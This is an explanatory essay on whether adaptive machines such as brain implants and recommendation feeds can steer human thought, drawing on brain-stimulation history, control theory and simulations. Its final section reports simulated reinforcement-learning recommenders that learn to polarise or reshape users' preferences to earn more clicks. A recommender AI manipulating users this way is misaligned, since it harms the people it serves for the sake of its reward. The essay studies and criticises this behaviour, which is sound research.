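# Can a machine's internal processes steer human thought? Two-way control between people and machines, and how to keep it accountable

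## What it means for a machine to steer a person

Some machines measure their users and act on them. A brain implant can adjust its current to the brain activity it records, and a recommendation feed can reorder itself after every pause and click. People direct these machines, the machines' output changes the people, and it can become hard to tell whose goal the outcome serves. Control engineers, neuroscientists, psychologists and lawyers have each studied part of this problem, often using conflicting terms. This section therefore defines the terms first, starting with a medical device because it is the easiest case.

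### One loop and its parts

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from an implanted electrode. In the adaptive version, the implant also records brain activity. According to an unsigned 2026 essay, *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the usual signal is the strength of beta-band activity (13 to 30 cycles per second) in a deep structure called the subthalamic nucleus. The device uses each reading to set the voltage or frequency of the next pulses, which change the cells' activity and therefore the next reading.

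The recording electrode is the sensor and the pulses are the action. The target (also called the "reference" or "set point") is the value or state that the controller acts to bring about, here perhaps a beta rhythm below some chosen strength. The machine's internal state lies between sensor and action, and consists of the variables that determine what the machine does next. In the implant, these include the latest estimate of the rhythm and the settings of the rule that converts the estimate into a voltage. In a chat assistant, they include the activations of a neural network, which are the millions of numbers it computes to produce each word. The patient's brain, which also has an internal state, completes the loop between the pulses and the electrode.

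A closed-loop system measures the effect of its last action and uses the measurement to choose the next one. An open-loop system follows a fixed plan and never measures the effect, as with an older stimulator that delivers the same pulses all day. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made this distinction early, proposing that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. The paper contrasts this with an imagined machine aimed at a light it cannot detect, which may well hit the light but cannot correct its course on the way.

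Whether a brain implant is open loop or closed loop depends on what one counts as part of the system. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that clinicians rely entirely on the patient's behaviour, including the patient's own reports, when they place an electrode and choose its settings. The older implant is open loop on its own, but the implant, clinician and patient together form a slow closed loop.

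A loop is two-way when each party's state depends on the other's. Brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity and turn it into commands or text, become two-way in the hardware sense when they also stimulate the brain. A feed that logs a viewer's pause and changes what appears next is also two-way, without any electrodes, if the new content changes the viewer. The person is an active part of the loop too. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin) argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If that is right, a person and an adaptive machine are two coupled controllers, each able to disturb what the other controls, and finding out which one is in control requires measurement.

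### Three channels into a mind

In *Evolution of Physical Control of the Brain* (Delgado, 1965), a lecture given in New York, the physiologist José Delgado said that until about the 1940s science had treated the brain as a "black box" that could be reached only through the senses. The lecture was about a newer method, applying electric current directly to brain tissue. Magnetic fields can also excite the brain from outside the skull, though Horgan (2005), in *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips*, reports Delgado's caution that their power and precision fall off quickly with distance.

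Electric currents and magnetic fields bypass the eyes and ears, so a person cannot look away from them. In principle they can affect movement, sensation, alertness and mood, but they convey specific content poorly because the response depends on circuits the brain already has. Delgado (1969), in *Physical Control of the Mind*, thought it highly improbable that anyone could record the electrical trace of a thought, apply it to a second person and have that person recognise it. Delgado wrote that stimulation might create a wish to press a lever, but could not direct the sequence of movements without that wish. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein was more sceptical. Schleim (2021), in *Neurorights in History*, lists five limits that Valenstein set out in 1973: surgeons cannot place electrodes exactly, brains differ, a person's history and personality shape the response, the situation also shapes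 it, and learning alters all of this over time.

Images, sounds and sentences take the older route through the senses, which Delgado himself described as an easy way into the depths of the nervous system. This second channel can carry very specific content. A photograph of a particular kitchen will probably make a patient think of that kitchen at once, which no surgeon can do by choosing a current. The person can shut their eyes, but the harder problem for the machine is finding, among all possible pictures, one that will produce the target response. An encoding model, which is a statistical model that predicts brain activity from a stimulus, often using a neural network's internal state, offers a way to choose. A computer can run it over thousands of candidates before anyone sees one.

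The third channel consists of words, rewards and menus of options, through which a machine can influence a person's beliefs, preferences and decisions. The second channel can also use sentences, but only as stimuli that evoke a response in the brain. In the third channel, a sentence works through its meaning or through what follows from the person's answer. It may present a claim to accept, a payoff or a list to choose from. A menu can also steer people by leaving options out, since people seldom choose what they do not know is available.

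Rewards can also change the activity of a single neuron. In Eberhard Fetz's experiment, *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), monkeys received a food pellet when one neuron in the movement area of the cortex fired at a high rate, usually with a sound or visual display tracking the rate. After several training sessions, they could raise the firing rate of newly isolated cells by 50 to 500 percent without any electrical stimulation.

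A designer can combine channels. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a 1963 experiment at Tulane University in which researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures of a man's brain and gave him a lever and a button that switched on "rewarding" or "aversive" sites. The experiment used electrical current as the reward and the arrangement of the lever and button as the menu of options.

### Influence, steering and control

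Influence is any effect one party has on another. Steering is influence selected because it moves a person toward a target. Control is steering that keeps reaching its target despite disturbances, including the person's resistance.

One of Delgado's patients shows how influence can turn into steering. While exploring treatments for the man's epilepsy, Delgado and two colleagues stimulated his caudate nucleus, a deep brain structure involved in voluntary movement. The man, who had been reserved and worried about his illness, began to joke and sing loudly, and the euphoria lasted about ten minutes. The researchers had not chosen the current for its effect on his mood, so this was influence. But the same change followed three separate sessions, and Koivuniemi and Otto argue that producing it was purposeful once the researchers could anticipate it. By then the researchers were steering him, even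 if their motive was only curiosity.

Delgado's experiment on a cat called Nero illustrates the difference between steering and control. Passing 0.6 milliamperes into Nero's cortex made its right front leg bend slightly. The same current had no visible effect while Nero was leaping down from a table, and the cat landed perfectly. At 1.8 milliamperes, the leg bent in mid-air and spoiled the landing. The weak current could steer the leg only when Nero wasn't using it for something else. Only the strong current approached control, and it did so by force, since no sensor measured the leg's movement and adjusted the current.

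*Implantation of Multilead Electrode Assemblies and Radio Stimulation of the Brain*, by Delgado, Bradley and colleagues, describes a similar effect in a chimpanzee. Caudate stimulation made the animal lose interest in food and stop pressing a lever for it, but strong fear or hunger let it override the effect. One human patient, asked to keep the fingers of one hand extended during stimulation, could not stop them from closing. He told Delgado, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will."

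Consent is a separate matter. Koivuniemi and Otto reserve the phrase "mind control" for stimulation that changes a person's behaviour deliberately and without their consent. This definition would include much steering that falls well short of what engineers mean by control, but would exclude stimulation that a tremor patient asked for, however reliably it works.

Agency is a person's actual capacity to act on their own goals and to revise those goals. Sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action. The two usually go together, but the feeling doesn't prove the capacity. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, note that the feeling of control can be illusory. They cite a dot-moving game with delayed responses in which players felt more agency when a computer ignored their wrong commands than when it executed every command. Conversely,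 a pilot who has chosen to engage an autopilot and can disengage it keeps full agency, but may feel little authorship of the turn that follows.

Delgado reported a case that writers on free will often retell. Stimulation near the front of a patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain, made the patient turn the head and move slowly to one side, as if looking for something. This happened six times over two days. Each time the patient regarded the movement as spontaneous and gave a reason for it, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise. The current may have forced the movement, which the patient then claimed as their own. Delgado also considered that it might have produced a hallucination, such as a noise, which gave the patient a good reason to turn. The patient's explanations fit both readings, so we can't tell from them whether the current directly caused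 a movement or changed what the patient perceived.

### Why the machine's state matters

The user of a complex device cannot see its internal dynamics and must infer them from its behaviour. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) call this "epistemic vulnerability" in *Trust as Extended Control*. Many different internal states can produce the same behaviour. An implant that lowers its current at night may be responding to a calmer rhythm, or its settings may have drifted. A feed that offers a sad song may be matching a mood or prolonging it.

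According to Schoeller and colleagues, users trust a device more as they become confident in predicting it. They build this confidence by comparing expected and actual sensations, much as people do to recognise their own movements. This seems plausible as psychology, and it suggests why trust is weak evidence about what a machine is steering toward. A machine can behave entirely predictably while working toward something the user never chose, and if it steers smoothly, it will produce few surprises.

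Adaptive machines add a further difficulty, because their internal rules can change after the user has got used to them. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises the possibility of a stimulator that keeps updating its own policy and gradually departs from the behaviour its makers validated, without setting off any alarm. Neither patient nor clinician could inspect why it delivered a particular pulse. The essay offers no recorded case of such drift, so the hazard is inferred from the design. But the imbalance of information is real, because the implant takes readings from inside the patient's head and the patient has no comparable way to monitor the implant.

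### Wiener's feedback and Delgado's bull

The idea that one theory of control might cover people and machines came out of wartime gunnery. *The Birth of Cybernetics* (Pickering) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between their current state and a goal. He named the new field cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman". Later, he worried about the goals themselves. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that a machine playing a war game by rules that do not match what a country wants could sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

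Delgado, at Yale, built a "stimoceiver" that sent out brain recordings by radio and received commands to stimulate, usually from a person (Lorusso, Mohan and Jacobs, 2022, *Jose Delgado*). On a ranch in Córdoba in 1963 or 1964 (accounts differ), he stood in front of a charging bull named Lucero, pressed a button and stopped it. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page. Delgado believed he had suppressed the bull's aggression, but Valenstein thought the current had probably only interrupted its movement. The fullest account is a Spanish book chapter by Delgado, which Marzullo translated and discussed in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls* (2017). It mostly supports Valenstein's view. Similar stimulation made a feeding bull stop chewing and a walking bull stop walking, while a second animal, Cayetano, turned in circles. Lucero resumed the charge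 as soon as the current ended. Delgado did report elsewhere that repeated stimulation left the bulls tolerant of people in the ring for several minutes, but he published no behavioural scores, and apparently nobody examined the brains afterwards to confirm where the electrodes had been.

### A question that an experiment could answer

A spectator who sees a bull stop in the ring can't tell whether something changed what the bull wants or only stopped it. Any claim that a machine has steered a mind faces the same difficulty.

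Delgado believed that a less famous experiment deserved more attention, and it is closer to a case of a machine steering a person. The apparatus detected spindles, a distinctive pattern of electrical activity, in the amygdala of a chimpanzee named Paddy. It automatically followed each one with an unpleasant stimulation elsewhere in her brain. Horgan reports that the spindles fell by half after two hours and by 99 percent within six days. This was a closed loop in which a target built into the machine determined what the brain did. Paddy also became quieter, less attentive and less motivated, but nobody can say what losing the spindles felt like to her, or whether it felt like anything.

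We can at least ask people about their mental states, although the patient with the slippers is a reminder that their answers may not settle the matter. A convincing test would change only the machine's state or its target. If everyone who watches a fixed film cries at the same scene, the film-maker's plan explains the crying, regardless of what the projector's circuits were doing. The test would also need to compare what the person perceived, felt, chose or believed with what they would have outside the loop, and to measure this separately from bodily movement. We could then test whether a machine's state can, through a target, determine a mental state that the person would not otherwise have had.

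## Control theory: which side of a loop is in control

On a cold night, a thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel, and the room stays at 20 degrees. Records of fuel use and room temperature would show almost no relation between them, although the furnace heats the room. Fuel use would track the outdoor temperature almost perfectly, although the thermostat has no sensor outside. Records of a loop that works well can therefore be misleading about what causes what, so a test of who steers whom has to change something in the loop or its surroundings, not just record what happens.

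### Why watching the loop is not enough

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that senses one variable and keeps changing its output for as long as that variable is off target. An outside disturbance pushes on the same variable. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it directly moved and of −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller did not sense. A good controller's output cancels the disturbance, so the controlled variable hardly moves, and its correlation with the output stays near zero even with more data.

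When a person and an adaptive machine act on the same thing, a log may show their actions mirroring each other, but the mirroring doesn't reveal which of them is in control. A second simulation by Kennaway suggests that changing a controller's target can help settle this. When the target varied too, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.998 with the target and only −0.031 with the disturbance. A living organism's target is internal and may be hard to find, but an operator can often read or set a machine's target.

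Records also contain no information about inputs that never occurred. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, demonstrated this with simulated systems that rest in one of two stable states until an input tips them into the other. Two such systems that differ only in their sensitivity to the input behave identically while the input is zero. The team trained two identical neural networks on 60 systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on runs with random pulses, then adapted each to 20 new systems. For one of these, the network trained on undisturbed runs estimated nearly the same forces with and without a pulse. It predicted that the pulse would tip the system into the other state, but too late, and it had not learned what the pulse did. The network trained on pulses recovered the two-state structure of 18 of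 the 20 new systems from two or three measurements.

The researchers gave both networks exact rates of change, which no brain recording provides, so the task was easier than it would be with real recordings. Even with exact rates, a log of how people behave under one unchanging ranking rule isn't enough to determine how strongly the rule affects them.

### A worked example with two targets

The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real product. Suppose a person wants to spend 60 minutes a day on a feed, and the feed's ranking rule works toward 120. Call the actual time x, on a scale where 0 means 60 minutes and 1 means 120. Each day x changes by

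k_h(r_h − x) + k_m(r_m − x)

Here r_h is the person's target and r_m is the machine's. The gains, k_h and k_m, set how strongly each side corrects the gap between x and its target. With k_h = 0.1, k_m = 0.3, r_h = 0 and r_m = 1, x settles where the two corrections cancel, at 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, or 105 minutes.

A log would now show a flat line at 105 minutes, but so would the log of a person who wanted 105 minutes and used a feed with no target. The intervention test separates the two cases. In this loop, raising the machine's target by one unit, to 180 minutes, raises x by 0.75 of a unit, while raising the person's target by one unit instead raises x by 0.25. If the feed had no target, changing the ranking rule's setting would not change x. Control is therefore a matter of degree, and the machine has three-quarters of it in this loop.

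Now suppose the person's target drifts toward x by 1 percent of the gap each day, as if people came to want a little more of whatever they were getting. A change in what a person wants that is caused by interacting with a system is called a preference shift. Since x always lies between the two targets, the person's target only moves toward the machine's. Both x and the person's target end up at the machine's target of 120 minutes, and the remaining gap halves about every 93 days.

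A much weaker machine eventually gets the same result. With k_m = 0.01, a tenth of the person's gain, x at first settles at only 0.09, or about 65 minutes. It still ends at 120 minutes, but the remaining gap takes about 830 days to halve.

This result depends on the assumption that nothing else anchors the person's target. Real people have jobs, friends, and memories of what they used to want. Suppose these pull the target back toward its original value by some percentage of the distance each day.

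| Machine's gain | Daily pull of the anchor | Final x | Person's final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The machine's gain affects where the system ends up only if there is an anchor; otherwise it affects only the speed. An anchor a tenth as strong as the drift roughly halves the weak machine's effect but barely reduces the strong one's.

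The example also assumes the machine's target is fixed. If that target drifted toward x by 1 percent a day as well, as it might in a system that learns from its user, both sides would move and meet at 0.75.

Drift also affects how long a test must run. An experimenter who raised the machine's target and measured x a week later would attribute about three-quarters of the outcome to the machine. If they measured it after several years without an anchor, they would attribute all of it to the machine. Nobody has measured the 1 percent drift, and it may be zero for many of the things people care about, but a short experiment could easily miss a drift that slow.

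### People push back

Yin holds that organisms in general are controllers, so the person in this example is one too. William Powers began developing this idea, known as perceptual control theory, in the 1950s. Mansell (2011), in *Control of Perception Should be Operationalized as a Fundamental Property*, sums it up in Powers's phrase that behaviour is "the control of perception". People keep their balance on rocky ground in a wind by constantly varying their muscle contractions, so no fixed response goes with any fixed stimulus. In an example from *The Psychologist*, jar lids differ in tightness, but people get them open by applying whatever force each one needs.

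*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, 2011) describes a basic loop in which only the target and the disturbance vary independently. When a machine acts on something a person controls, its action is a disturbance, and the person cancels it, perhaps without noticing. To have an effect, the machine then has to overpower the correction or change the target the person is correcting toward.

This complicates the intervention test. Kennaway notes that an experimenter who tries to set a controlled variable directly must either overwhelm the controller, which then no longer behaves normally, or become one more disturbance. For example, a candle beside a thermostat cools the rest of the room, and someone unaware of the thermostat might look for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles. Powers used this difficulty as the basis for the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter applies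 a mild disturbance that should change a variable and, if the variable stays the same, looks for whatever is opposing the disturbance. An experiment in which a machine tries to influence a person and the person doesn't shift may therefore have found resistance rather than no effect.

Two good controllers with different targets for the same variable can seriously damage each other. Powers writes, in a book passage quoted by the blog New Savanna (2013), that the better the control systems are, the more violent and disabling their conflict becomes. The worked example supports this. At 105 minutes, before any drift, the person's correction removes 4.5 minutes a day and the feed's adds 4.5. If both gains double, each side corrects by 9 minutes and x stays at 105. If both sides kept increasing their output until the gap closed, as Kennaway's controller does, the outputs would grow in opposite directions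 until one side reached its limit. The other side would then fully reach its target.

Once the person's target has drifted all the way to the machine's, the two no longer conflict and both corrections fall to zero. An observer who sees no resistance can't tell whether the machine never steered the person or has finished doing so.

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes people and AI systems as coupled control loops. One of its criteria for a good coupling is "reference consonance", which requires that the person's and the machine's targets not contradict each other on key aims. The paper presents the model as a framework that still needs testing. Consonance seems a sensible aim for a shared task, but a designer could reach it by fitting the machine to the person or by waiting for the person to drift toward the machine's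 target. A measurement taken at the end would not distinguish these cases, which is a problem for any standard that relies on agreement between the two sides.

It also matters who chose the machine's target. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) separates authority over a process from its execution, as when a remote operator decides how a robot will look around and the robot does the looking. Similarly, a feed's ranking rule implements a target that a company may have chosen. The intervention test can show that x follows r_m, but not who chose r_m.

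### How much variety a controller needs

People differ from one another and change from week to week, which might seem to protect them from any machine with a limited set of responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this intuition precise with his law of requisite variety, which the Cybernetics Society's archive words as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose twelve disturbances would lead to twelve different results under any single response. A regulator with three responses can at best cut the twelve results to four. To get the same result every time, it needs twelve responses and must match them correctly to the disturbances.

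*Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove. In both cases, the amount of information that passes through the correcting side limits the correction. A stimulator with four settings can't hold a whole brain in a chosen state, whatever its software. A chat assistant can produce an enormous number of different sentences, so it is more likely to be limited by what it can detect about the person and how well it can match a sentence to what it detects.

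The law protects people less than it appears to, because it applies only to variety in the outcome that the controller regulates. A feed that works toward a single number, such as 120 minutes, needs far less variety than its users have, because it doesn't need to regulate what they think about during that time. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes an even simpler case, a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements. These two actions are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poison in a fairly complex environment, because that environment has enough favourable places.

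### What "controllable" means

Control theorists call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. In the linear case, the next state is Ax + Bu, where x is the current state, u is the input, A describes how the parts of the system act on each other, and B describes which parts the input reaches directly. An input moves those parts first (B), then the parts they act on (AB), then the parts those act on (A²B), and so on. The system passes the standard test for controllability if these directions together cover every dimension of the state. *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult* sets out this test for a worm's nervous system. Two identical, unconnected cells that receive the same input fail the test because the input has no effect on the difference between them.

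Controllability in this sense is weaker than control, because the test assumes that the engineer knows A and B and that nothing disturbs the system. The test also doesn't measure how much energy is needed to move the state. Engineers calculate that from a matrix called the controllability Gramian, whose eigenvalues measure how far a given amount of input energy moves the state in different directions. The energy needed to move one unit in the hardest direction is about 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue, so if that eigenvalue is near zero, the system is controllable in theory but not in practice.

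### Can one region control a brain?

Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015), in *Controllability of structural brain networks*, applied this mathematics to people. They mapped the white-matter connections between 234 brain regions in eight adults, treated each map as the matrix of a linear system, and asked whether input to a single region could bring the whole network to any state. The smallest eigenvalues averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³, while the largest were always at least 1. They concluded that the brain can in theory be controlled from one region, but that this is extremely hard in practice. They also found that densely connected regions are best at moving the network into easily reached states, and sparsely connected regions are best at moving it into states that are hard to reach. *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind*, a 2016 paper, discussed using such maps to choose where stimulation might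 guide cognition.

Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017) objected in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* that the theoretical claim doesn't hold either. The standard deviation of those eigenvalues was 4.8 × 10⁻²³, larger than their mean, so they can't be distinguished from zero. Even taken at face value, they imply an energy of about 10²³ in units where the easiest movement takes 1 or less. In four other datasets, controlling the network required between 16 and 28 percent of the regions. When Tu and colleagues rewired the connections at random, the relation between a region's connectedness and its supposed control role stayed the same, which suggests that it reveals little about brains in particular.

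Pasqualetti and others on the original side replied in 2019. According to Suweis, Tu and colleagues (*Brain Controllability*, 2019), Pasqualetti and colleagues attributed the confusion to numerical methods that fail on problems like this one, and cited a separate proof that a particular brain network is controllable from a particular region. Suweis and colleagues accepted that the new method might work, but noted that the 2015 results required networks to be controllable from every region. Pasqualetti and colleagues also found that real and random networks differ. Suweis and colleagues traced this to how each side assigned strengths to the random connections.

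Their most damaging point is that a linear model approximates a nonlinear brain only for small departures from some resting state, and the enormous inputs that single-region control requires would take the brain far outside that range. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* cites evidence that linear models describe the activity seen in brain scans adequately and that nonlinear ones add little. This answers the objection only in part, because the evidence concerns the activity scanners record and doesn't show whether linear models would hold under such large inputs.

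The critics have the better case on whether one region can fully control the brain, and Gu and colleagues had conceded from the start that such control would be impractical. But steering needs much less than full control. A machine that shifts someone's mood only has to move the brain in one useful direction, and the eigenvalue for the hardest direction has no bearing on whether that is possible.

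A machine also doesn't have to work through one region. A follow-up by Gu and colleagues, *Optimal Trajectories of Brain State Transitions* (2016), calls the brain "practically uncontrollable" from a single point and studies input at many points instead. Its prime example is cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, which it describes as a pattern of activations spread over space and time. If that description is right, conversation can act on the brain at many points, which a single electrode can't, and the difficulty of controlling the brain from one site doesn't show that words can't control it.

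### Steering simulated brains

Engineers have since moved to nonlinear models and more inputs. In *Scalable iterative Gramian synthesis for control-affine systems*, Yu, Tamekue and colleagues (2026) computed inputs for a 100-region model fitted to human brain scans. With a separate input to every region, their method brought the model to a chosen state with an error of around a billionth. With 50 inputs, the error was about one part in 100,000 after 50 rounds of calculation. For the 50-input test, they first ran the model with a random input and used the state it ended in as the target, so they knew the target was reachable. The computed input reached that state with about a third less effort than the random one, by the paper's measure.

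Steady stimulation can reach fewer states than stimulation that varies over time. Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2025), in *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs*, studied steady inputs, like the weak direct current that some devices pass through the scalp. Over short times, the states these inputs can reach form a slice with only as many dimensions as there are independent inputs. With five electrodes on a 100-region model, that slice would have five dimensions. In their simplest example of steady input failing, the system's state rotates, and a constant push lasting exactly one full turn leaves it where it started, even if the push can act on every part. A push that varies over time avoids this problem. Implant pulses also usually have to balance positive and negative charge, and *Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Charge-Balanced Inputs* (2025) derives the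 optimal inputs that obey this rule.

These methods all start from a model of the system, but the algorithm in *Data-Driven Control of Neuronal Networks with Population-Level Measurement* (Vu, Singhal and colleagues, 2023) does not. It controlled 50 simulated neurons through a single input, using only a noisy reading of their average voltage. It repeatedly changed the input slightly, measured the result and adjusted the input. It broke up the neurons' synchronised firing in 14 rounds and, in a separate test, created synchrony in 31. This fits Kennaway's observation that a controller needs to sense the variable it controls but doesn't need a model of its surroundings. It also fits Ashby's law, because the target was one number rather than the state of each neuron.

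None of this work tested living brains. A state in these models is a list of activity levels, which nobody can yet reliably translate into a particular thought or wish. Experiments are needed to find out whether computed inputs can steer real brain activity. The simulations suggest, though, that a machine wouldn't need to understand a person to steer one, provided it could measure the intended effect and try again.

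### Is all communication influence?

Control differs from influence in what happens when the person resists. Teachers, novelists and friends influence people all the time, and nobody proposes to regulate those relationships as control systems. A sceptic could argue that a machine that influences its users is doing nothing new, and would be right as far as influence goes.

Kennaway contrasts a thermostat with a nail, which may hold something in place very well but doesn't draw on a source of energy to keep a variable at a target. A printed advertisement is closer to the nail. In the worked example without drift, a feed that adds a fixed 4.5 minutes a day, whatever the person does, leads to the same 105 minutes of use as the adaptive feed. If the person then decides to quit and sets their own target to zero minutes, use falls by the full hour with the fixed push, to 45 minutes. With the adaptive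 feed, it falls by only 15 minutes, to 90. A feed that kept raising its push until the gap closed would bring the person back to 120. Both kinds of feed influence the person, but only an experiment that changes the person's target reveals how differently the feeds respond.

The sceptic can answer that people do this too. A salesperson notices hesitation and changes the pitch, and a therapist adjusts to every reply. This is a better objection, because it shows that feedback alone doesn't make influence sinister. But when two friends argue, each can usually move the other, as in the version of the example where both targets drift. The case for concern is strongest when one side's target stays fixed, the other's can move, and the side that moves can't see the target it is moving toward. This concern also applies to some salespeople.

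A machine that learns from its results may acquire an incentive to change its users even if nobody specified that goal, a possibility with no close parallel in a sales pitch.

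## Models and simulations of systems that learn to influence their users

The developer of a learning system picks a reward, such as clicks or viewing time, and an algorithm adjusts the system toward behavior that has produced more of it. If the reward depends on how users react later, the system can increase it by changing the users.

### How the incentive arises

Suppose a video app recommends one video a day (the numbers are invented). Viewers with varied tastes are hard to predict and click on half of the recommendations. Viewers with a strong interest in true crime click on 80 percent of the true-crime videos. The app can create this interest in a viewer with varied tastes by recommending only true crime for ten days, but the viewer clicks on only 30 percent of the videos during that time.

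Over 30 days, varied recommendations get 15 clicks on average. Ten days of true crime get 3 clicks and the next 20 days get 16, for a total of 19. Changing the viewer therefore produces more clicks than varied recommendations over any period longer than about 17 days.

For the app to learn this, its reward has to count later clicks, those clicks have to depend on the viewer's tastes, and recommendations have to be able to change those tastes. The algorithm also has to try the ten-day sequence and credit it with the clicks that follow. If training then keeps the sequence because of those clicks, the app is steering the viewer, even though clicks were its only specified target. This can happen without a designer who wants more true-crime fans or a machine that has any concept of taste.

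Most of the simulations below assume that recommendations change tastes. There is some evidence for this in people. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) found that a recommender's "like" and "dislike" cues shifted listeners' ratings of songs, and that dislike cues had a larger effect when listeners trusted the system more.

### Incentives that training hides

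Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender's inputs are its users, so the shift can affect what those users want or who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away. The shift can also be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm makes crashes rarer in the data it receives.

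Developers often keep an algorithm from acting on the incentive to influence its users by training it only on immediate results. An algorithm that scores each recommendation by the immediate click does not credit ten days of true-crime recommendations with any effect on what the user clicks later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" because it still exists but the algorithm behaves as if it did not. They wanted to know how easily a change in training would reveal it.

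In one of their tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always pays half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's payoff by a full point. An agent that always defects loses half a point per round, while one that always cooperates breaks even. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

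The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate. The reward was unchanged, but the copying step compared learners after their earlier moves had affected their results. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes cooperated without any copying. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, because its current move tended to match its last one. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but in a recommender the same behavior would mean accepting less reward now to change users in ways that bring more reward later.

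The team also simulated a news site where seeing an article makes people more interested in its topic, and people who like the top article come back more often. Across 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The simulation is built so that readers drift under any recommender, so the training methods are best compared at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy, but less at low accuracy.

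Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that a learner that changes one set of users moves on before it can benefit from the change. This reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the ordinary level in most conditions, but it worked poorly on the simulated news site. A developer who had tested the remedy only on the game would have overestimated its effectiveness.

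### User tampering

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. Recommenders that use it are usually designed to plan ahead, so they are exposed to any incentive to change their users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace the causal path from a recommendation to the user's unobserved opinions, then to later clicks and reward. If a system can earn more reward by changing those opinions, it can learn to do so, which they call user tampering.

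A system that can change its users' preferences hasn't necessarily learned to do so. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. This test distinguishes steering from accidental influence, which isn't possible from a log of clicks, but it requires simulating that other world.

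Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources for 30 rounds, serving five users with different starting tastes. The "strong left" user, for instance, initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the rest. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

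With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the rounds on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing posts, which the users had by then become much keener on. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the recommender had no way to polarise, got posts that matched their existing tastes. The recommender behaved the same way with users it had not been trained on.

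This worked because the users resisted. People can defeat a machine that pushes them directly by correcting for the push, but these users reacted against opposing posts, and their reaction raised the reward. A machine that learns from results can use a predictable reaction in either direction. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a different defence, in which people sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. Ignoring a post probably gives a system less to exploit than reacting against it.

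A simple alternative policy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for ten rounds and then staying with whichever source had done best. Repeated training still converged on tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat this as a reason for more concern, since the algorithm settled on a harmful policy when a safer one was nearly as good. It is also mildly encouraging, because forbidding the tampering would have reduced the reward only slightly.

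A model with five users and one rule about polarisation is much simpler than a commercial feed. Companies do use reinforcement learning in recommenders, but published tests mostly don't measure whether these systems change users' tastes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews live tests at YouTube in which changes to such a recommender altered watch time by less than one percent. These tests covered only components, and one reported effect covered only five days, so they don't show how much the whole system affects viewers. Watch time also doesn't measure whether viewers' tastes have changed.

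### Measuring the shift and penalising it

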